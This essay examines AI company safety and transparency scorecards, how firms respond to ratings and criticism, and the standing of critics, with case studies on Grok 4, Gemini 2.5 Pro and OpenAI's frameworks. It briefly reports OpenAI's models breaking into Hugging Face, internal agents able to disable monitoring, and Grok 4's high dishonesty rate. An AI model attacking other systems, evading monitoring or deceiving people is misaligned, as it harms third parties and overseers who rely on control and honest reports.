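Protection against the theft of model weights is an example. The study of the White House pledges found no public evidence of such protection from 11 of 16 companies. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies got credit for disclosing their measures. Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to new disclosures that their index prompted, but the two studies also covered different companies and asked somewhat different questions. Outsiders now know more about these defences, but the defences themselves may not have changed.

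Some of the disclosures didn't last. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power use, energy use and carbon emissions. A year later, with a newer model, it disclosed none of these.

### Why the transparency average fell

Some companies became much more secretive, but the drop from 58 to 41 doesn't measure secrecy alone, because the researchers also rewrote most of the questions. Only 9 of the hundred indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Several of the revised ones are stricter. For example, a company could once get a point for saying its language model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

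The list of companies also changed. Going by the published scores, the four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22 points, while the nine returning companies averaged about 49. So roughly half of the 17-point fall comes from adding four companies that disclose very little.

Fewer companies cooperated too. Only 7 of the 23 that the researchers contacted sent a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. One company declined because its team was too busy, and another didn't consider itself an AI developer. A third thought this sort of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses.

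The new questions can't easily explain why returning companies' scores fell by such different amounts. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14 and Meta 29. Mistral lost 37, falling from 55 to 18 (Stanford University, 2025). Mistral didn't submit a report this time, which may have lowered its score, but neither did Anthropic. Meta did submit one and still lost almost half its score. Even so, the revised questions may have suited some companies better than others. Comparing each company's answers on the nine unchanged indicators would be a fairer test, though nine are too few to say much about any one company.

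At the other extreme, IBM scored 95. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that a company's score depends mostly on how much it chooses to prioritise transparency. That seems only partly right, because some companies have better reasons to prioritise it. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, those that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that deal mainly with consumers averaged about 23. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model may face legal trouble if the training data was pirated, so it has a reason to ask where the data came from, while hardly any consumers ask that before using a chatbot.

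IBM also has less to hide. It says its flagship model cost about $10 million to build, which is very little for this industry. The companies with the most expensive models face copyright lawsuits and have rivals who want to know their methods.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company could earn nearly full marks. If companies gave up only on standards that nobody could meet, we would expect more of them to have tried to approach that score. Anthropic came closest among the leading developers, with 46.

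### Other ratings of AI companies

SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks on a percentage scale. In July 2025 it judged no company better than "weak". Anthropic scored highest at 35%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. The Future of Life Institute published grades the same month that put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Both could be right, because SaferAI rated written policies, whereas the institute also considered research and outside testing. But a company that cares about its rank can cite whichever scorecard ranks it higher.

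The Future of Life Institute's scorecard also uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its domain on safety frameworks, though the institute's own reviewers set the grades. When the two scorecards agree that a framework is poor, their agreement is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

The institute also takes some of its evidence on safety research from AI Lab Watch, a site run by Zach Stein-Perlman. As of July 2026, he had last updated it in September 2025, and the institute had to add more recent research itself. Such a lapse matters more for a scorecard than for an ordinary study, because a company has little reason to improve for the sake of a rating if it doubts it will be rated again next year.

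### What rated companies do in other industries

Researchers have better data on the effects of environmental ratings because American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government. Researchers can therefore check whether a company polluted less after a bad rating, without relying on what the company says or on a second rating.

In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied how several hundred companies responded to ratings by KLD, an agency that advised investors on which companies were socially responsible. Companies that initially got poor environmental ratings later improved more than companies with better ratings or none. The difference came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and those that still had cheap ways to improve.

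The companies at the bottom responded most, which is encouraging for people who publish bad grades. The transparency index fits this pattern. Amazon rose from 12 points in 2023, the lowest score that year, to 39 in 2025, and AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 66. Of the six companies graded in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. Companies that start at the bottom have the most easy improvements left to make. They are also the most likely to rise by chance, because a very low score is usually partly bad luck.

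Both conditions that Chatterji and Toffel identified should matter for AI. Companies without a published framework can still take a cheap step, but Anthropic and OpenAI took most of the cheap steps years ago. A polluter in a regulated industry may also worry that a bad rating will attract inspectors. AI companies had little reason to worry about this before 2026, so earlier scorecards may be a poor guide to how companies will respond now that regulators can act on the ratings.

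In *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (2015), Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley studied whether companies' toxic emissions depend on how many of their peers are rated. Emissions were generally lower where more peers were rated, and under some conditions this held even for unrated companies. If AI companies behave the same way, grading a few more of them could influence both those already graded and some that remain ungraded. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies and omits several developers of fairly capable models.

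These studies can't settle whether AI companies respond the same way. Investors used KLD's ratings to decide which shares to buy, so a poor rating had a direct financial cost. It isn't clear that anyone with comparable power over AI companies uses safety grades that way.

### Rank and partial credit

Letter grades and a published ranking should overcome one problem with pass-or-fail standards, since a company can move up without meeting the whole standard. How well this works depends on how much a company gains from each step up, as in the price-setting argument for easier standards.

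Suppose DeepSeek published a safety framework as good as Google DeepMind's, and this raised its score in that domain by two points. Its overall score would rise by a third of a point, from 0.47 to 0.80, and its grade would go from F to D-. If Mistral did the same, its score would rise from 0.33 to 0.66 and it would still have an F, but it would narrowly pass xAI and move from last place to seventh. So a company can get credit for an effort that doesn't change its overall grade, at least from readers who also look at the ranking.

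The first steps earn less credit than this. xAI has a published framework and got a D in that domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have none and got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. Reviewers may well be right that xAI's framework doesn't deserve much more than a D. But if a company considering whether to write a framework looks at these grades, it will see that a mediocre one raises the grade by about one step, from a D- to a D.

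At the top of the scale, a company with a large enough lead can break its past promises and still truthfully say that reviewers rank it first for safety. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment between the last two editions, and one reviewer said its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". It still kept its overall C+ and had the best grade for its framework. Its overall score was 0.38 points above OpenAI's, so it would have lost first place over this one domain only if its framework grade had dropped from a B- to roughly an F.

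Ranking also doesn't stop all the companies from getting worse together. The four top-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened their pause commitments. Unlike a ranking, an absolute grade can show that kind of decline. This is a good reason for the institute to keep grading against a fixed standard, even if nobody gets an A.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the transparency index, between 31 and 46 points. Wan and colleagues suspect that these big developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a very high one. That would also explain why other companies didn't try to match IBM's score. But the five have a lot else in common, including their lawyers' worries about copyright, and this could produce similar scores even if none of them thought about rank.

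If a company mainly wants to avoid standing out as the worst, adding a very weak company to the list would take some pressure off the others. Mistral's addition kept DeepSeek out of last place in the summer, even though DeepSeek's score had fallen by at least half a point.

Companies at the bottom don't seem to behave alike. Kulp (2025) singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in the headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'*, a *Fortune* article on the winter edition. By the summer, Meta's grade had gone up a notch and the other two had failed. Meta had been the only company to get an F in 2024, so it clearly didn't give up for good. xAI's decision to stop answering the survey looks more like giving up, but xAI may also have expected bad marks for Grok whatever it said. DeepSeek has gone from an F to a D and back, and as far as the index shows, it has never made much effort.

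Some companies at the bottom may never have cared about their grade. The index's reviewers are mostly Western academics, and many of DeepSeek's users probably haven't heard of the index. A low grade wouldn't discourage a company that doesn't care about it. An easier scale might raise that company's grade from an F to a D without giving it any more reason to seek a higher one.

So far, an unreachable A doesn't seem to have stopped companies from earning points lower on the scale, mostly by disclosing more and writing longer policies. The Future of Life Institute says its recommendations would let companies raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", and that may be true for Mistral or DeepSeek. But its first recommendation to Anthropic is to restore the pause commitment. Anthropic could lose its place at the front of the industry by doing so, and half a grade is very little incentive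 to take that risk.

### What a causal test would need

The evidence that AI scorecards prompt companies to act comes largely from the people who make them. Wan and colleagues say, for example, that companies set up internal processes to prepare their transparency reports in 2024. It would be more convincing if a company said that a particular grade had led it to change a particular policy. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, because a company that had already decided on the change might credit the graders to please them.

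An experiment that graded a random half of the industry wouldn't work with nine companies, since one unusual company could determine the result. It would also deprive the public of grades for the other half.

Randomising the criteria would be more practical. The AI Safety Index has 37 indicators and nine companies, which gives 333 combinations. The institute could assess all of them in private, then publish detailed results and advice for a random half of each company's indicators. A year later, it could check whether companies had improved more on the published half. It would also have to check whether the unpublished half had got worse, because companies might move staff from those areas to the published ones, which would make the scorecard look more useful than it was.

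The institute could separate changes in companies from changes in grading by giving the current reviewers the winter evidence with dates and company names removed. If they graded it more harshly than the winter panel did, part of the apparent decline would come from stricter grading. Some reviewers would recognise the companies anyway, but an imperfect check would still help to interpret small changes like OpenAI's.

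The hardest thing to find is a measure of outcomes that companies don't control. Chatterji and Toffel could use emissions data that the law required. The nearest equivalent for AI would be tests that outsiders run on every company's models, such as timed attempts to get past the safeguards against biological weapons. A company's models should become harder to break if a low grade led it to improve its safeguards, but not if it only wrote a better policy.

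## Whether criticism still works when the critics fall short too

Suppose two teenagers in an art class each draw a bad dragon, and one makes fun of the other's. She tells him, "Let's see you do better." If he can't, he ought to take the remark back, however bad her dragon is. Philosophers would say he lacks standing, a critic's entitlement to blame others for a fault. AI companies miss so many of the same safety standards that few of them may have standing either.

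Patrick Todd's *Let's See You Do Better* (2024) uses examples like this to defend what he calls the "be better" norm, which says you may criticise someone by a given standard only if you do better by that standard yourself. Since blame is a kind of criticism, he thinks the norm also explains why people reject blame from someone guilty of the same thing. They might be right to resent such criticism, partly because a critic who overlooks his own bad dragon seems to be going out of his way to find fault.

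Todd accepts that a critic's failings don't affect whether the criticism is correct. In a film scene he discusses, Thomas Edison tells a workman that a spring is too strong to work. The workman says he would like to see Edison make a better one, and Edison replies that a fellow can tell a bad egg without being able to lay one. Todd thinks Edison can point out the fault even if he is bad at making springs, and would have to be better at it only if he were criticising the workman for the fault. Likewise, a company with a poor record can point out that a rival has published no test results, and anyone can check whether that is true.

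Philosophers disagree about whether admitting the same fault restores a critic's standing to blame others. Fritz and Miller think hypocrites lose it by blaming others for what they wouldn't blame in themselves, so someone who blames himself equally can keep it. Todd thinks self-blame makes no difference. He imagines a vegetarian who admits to ordering meat that day, says he feels terrible, and then angrily calls a friend who did the same a "contemptible animal killer". Todd names Bell, King and Dover among the philosophers who reject the whole idea of standing, but doesn't try to refute them.

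### Who may criticise whom

If every company fails a pass-or-fail standard, no company does better than any other, so under Todd's norm none of them may criticise another for failing. If nine companies all have different scores on a graded standard, the better company in each of the 36 pairs may criticise the worse one. A pass-or-fail standard allows at most 20 such criticisms, when four or five companies pass. But even under a graded standard, the lowest-scoring company may not criticise any other, and only outsiders may criticise the highest-scoring one.

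Outsiders usually meet Todd's norm without building anything. Todd considers a filmmaker who tells reviewers to make a better film themselves. The reviewers are really complaining that he presented amateurish work as professional, which they haven't done. Similarly, a member of parliament who has never trained an AI model can accuse a company of breaking a safety promise, because she hasn't broken that promise herself. Oddly, the norm also allows a company that promises nothing to criticise a rival that promised a great deal and delivered most of it.

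Some failures reveal more about a company's commitment than others. Todd points out that a gardener can care deeply about her orchids and still lose them because she lacks skill, whereas someone who lies can't have been fully committed to honesty. Keeping a powerful model inside a test environment is more like growing orchids, because companies are still learning how to do it. Publishing a safety report is more like telling the truth, since any company that has run the tests can do it.

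### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft, which also offers the model. Researchers at two rival companies soon attacked xAI for publishing no safety documentation, as Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, reported. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". Both appealed to the industry's custom of publishing model cards. Nolan tied the complaint to a specific promise, noting that xAI had agreed at Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about their risks.

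Both researchers' employers had shortcomings too. OpenAI had released models before their safety reports were ready, and earlier that year it had decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. In the remarks Al-Sibai quotes, Barak doesn't mention any of this, though he does say he hadn't wanted to post because he worked for a competitor. Marks conceded that OpenAI and Google "have issues", but argued that they at least tested their models and documented the results. His concession didn't include his own employer, Anthropic, which had loosened its security standard two months before.

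xAI's side challenged the facts rather than the critics' standing. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it was false that xAI had done no dangerous-capability tests, but he gave no results. The company itself didn't respond to Nolan's questions about a safety report.

xAI eventually published the report as its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, 42 days after the release. On a virology test where xAI puts human experts at 22.1%, Grok 4 scored 60% in one version and 71% in another. xAI said it had added filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Microsoft evaluated Grok 4 itself and found it less aligned than other models that Microsoft had evaluated and offered directly. The critics were therefore right to want the documentation, regardless of what their employers had done.

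xAI also reported a dishonesty rate of 43% for Grok 4 on the MASK test, so its main model already met the limit in the framework it published the same day.

The criticism may have prompted the card, but so may the EU rules for such models, which had taken effect on 2 August. xAI mentions in the card that its results cover versions available in the EU. The company had moved much faster on a more embarrassing problem. An earlier Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and Grok 4 sometimes found that name online when users asked for its surname. By 17 July, xAI had apologised for the earlier remarks, adjusted Grok 4's instructions and posted the changes publicly.

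### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Transformer accused Google of breaking promises to the US government. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) extended the accusation to promises made at international summits. Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental". On 16 April, 22 days after making the model available, Google published a six-page model card. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

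*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, makes a more detailed case against the company, citing two of the Seoul commitments. The first is to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had tested the model before release, so PauseAI claims only that it broke the spirit of this commitment by publishing late. The second is to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in the assessment. The second charge is stronger because in early April Google hadn't answered direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. On 28 April it added a mention of outside testers to the card, but didn't name them.

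On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers backed PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to say who tested its models and when. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Google's reply from the same day, in which Google said that its models underwent checks by the UK institute and others, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". This more or less answered the question, 142 days after Nolan and Kahn's article, but Google still didn't name the other testers or offer a timetable.

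Google could hardly accuse legislators of falling short of the same standard, since they don't build AI models. Its rivals were in a weaker position to criticize it, because OpenAI had published no report for GPT-4.1 and Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's.

The criticism doesn't seem to have fixed the problem. When Google updated Deep Think in February 2026, it cited an older model's evaluations. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, the public had been using that model for a week before Google published its card.

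### GPT-5.3-Codex and a second framework

OpenAI responded quickly to the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. By 10 February 2026, Fortune (2026) was reporting that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. OpenAI seems to have expected the objection, since according to Gallagher it had acknowledged in the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

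The reply settled little. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

In May, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which committed it to rating every new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting, the Midas Project could find no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and by September it was arguing that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53. OpenAI denied this and said it had evaluated the models under its older framework. The Midas Project objected that the older framework does not assess loss of control separately.

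### An offer instead of an accusation

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" so that they could check whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments. He promised that Anthropic would grant this access whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

A company that goes first can ask its rivals to follow without being told that it does no better. Amodei's proposal also let OpenAI agree without admitting a fault. But it is hard to know how much the proposal mattered, because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, also reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a joint body to test models, an idea Hassabis had proposed in July.

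Some Anthropic employees were also criticising the whole industry, including their own company. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, Marks and his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly supported him. Fortune (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Fritz and Miller would probably think that criticising their own company gave these employees more standing to criticise others. In Todd's view, warning people about a danger doesn't require standing.

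OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would require leading AI companies to embed outside evaluators. That is better evidence of sincerity than a matching pledge, since a law would still bind OpenAI if it changed its mind. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that such evaluators can't change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as a requirement to fix the problems they find.

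### Which charges got answers

Critics often make several charges at once, so it helps to consider them separately.

| Charge | Could outsiders check it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| xAI published no safety report for Grok 4 | Yes | xAI published one 42 days after release |
| xAI did no serious safety testing | No | An adviser denied it |
| Google published no safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Google published a short one 22 days after release |
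| Google wouldn't say whether the UK institute had tested the model | Yes | Google indicated in August that it had |
| Google's short report was too thin | Partly a matter of judgement | Google published a longer one in late June, as it had said it would |
| OpenAI left out a safeguard its framework required | Only if the wording was clear | OpenAI disputed the reading |
| OpenAI published no risk ratings under its second framework | Yes | OpenAI pointed to its older framework |

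Outsiders could easily check four of these charges, and in three of those cases the company eventually supplied what was missing. The other three charges were harder to check, and only the complaint about the thin report was followed by anything new, a longer version that Google had already planned. So a specific, checkable charge seems more likely to get an answer than a general accusation of recklessness.

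The difference may have more to do with how much work each demand required, though. The companies mostly supplied documents and statements, which take little effort once the testing is done. Adding a safeguard to a model already on sale would take much more, and when that was the demand, OpenAI argued about the wording. A company can also meet a precise demand without doing much about the underlying risk. The public learned more about Grok 4 from xAI's card, but publishing it didn't by itself make the model safer.

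Hardly any of these promises came with a date. The lawmakers asked Google for a timetable because a company that promises a report without setting a date can always say the report is coming. These cases therefore can't show how much a firm deadline would help.

Seven charges against three companies is a very small sample, and the charges drew attention because the companies were famous. If a company quietly fixed a problem after a private complaint, nobody would have written about it. The list also leaves out criticism that people decided not to make. Barak almost kept quiet because he worked for a competitor. Other researchers may have said nothing because their own companies were no better, and if so, the main damage from critics losing their standing wouldn't show up in these cases.

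### Whether criticism makes companies quieter

If overexposure is a serious problem, we would expect companies to respond to attacks by publishing less or making vaguer promises. One regular critic of AI companies gave this reasoning some support in July 2025, explaining that they wrote little about xAI because it did so little on safety that there was less to discuss. The critic thought this made xAI worse, but a company that wanted to avoid attention could conclude that doing less on safety attracts less of it.

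xAI nonetheless published more after the criticism of Grok 4. It reported safety results in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that November and again in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) the following April. In its later card for Grok 4.5, xAI describes the main purpose as detailing the model's capabilities. That could be a sign of declining interest in safety reporting, but a change in a card's stated purpose is weak evidence of how much safety testing a company does.

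Companies show clearer signs of avoiding specific promises. In its August 2025 framework, xAI writes that it "may utilize" its safety thresholds, which makes them sound optional. Anthropic also published a thinner document for SB 53, but it did so just before the law took effect, so it was probably responding more to the threat of legal penalties than to criticism. The Midas Project's use of OpenAI's second framework could give other companies a similar reason to leave numbered ratings out of their own.

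The cases don't show that the most outspoken advocates of safety are the easiest targets. In September 2026, Fortune found that Anthropic had largely avoided the criticism then aimed at the industry, most of which was going to OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face probably explains much of the difference, since it gave critics something worse to discuss than a company failing to do what it says.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is a harder test of whether openness benefits a company. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta blames the Hugging Face hack on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's spokesperson's reply that the state seemed to be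 singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This is close to the gardener's defence that orchids are hard to keep alive. It doesn't question California's standing to criticise, since the state hasn't let any models escape.

Critics can sometimes justify singling someone out. *A Modest Defence of Somewhat Selective Outrage* argues that communities have limited resources for enforcing norms and may do better to start with norms people already recognise. On this view, we should generally not object to selective critics unless we have independent evidence of bad motives. Even people who have never heard of a safety framework understand that breaking into another company's computers is wrong, so the attack was a reasonable place for California to start.

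But Bonta's case also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. He cites its report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. He also accuses it of a lack of transparency. OpenAI couldn't have hidden the attack by keeping quiet, because Hugging Face had disclosed it before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. But outsiders probably wouldn't have learned of the monitoring failures if OpenAI hadn't reported them. A company that finds a similar problem now has more reason to keep it to itself.
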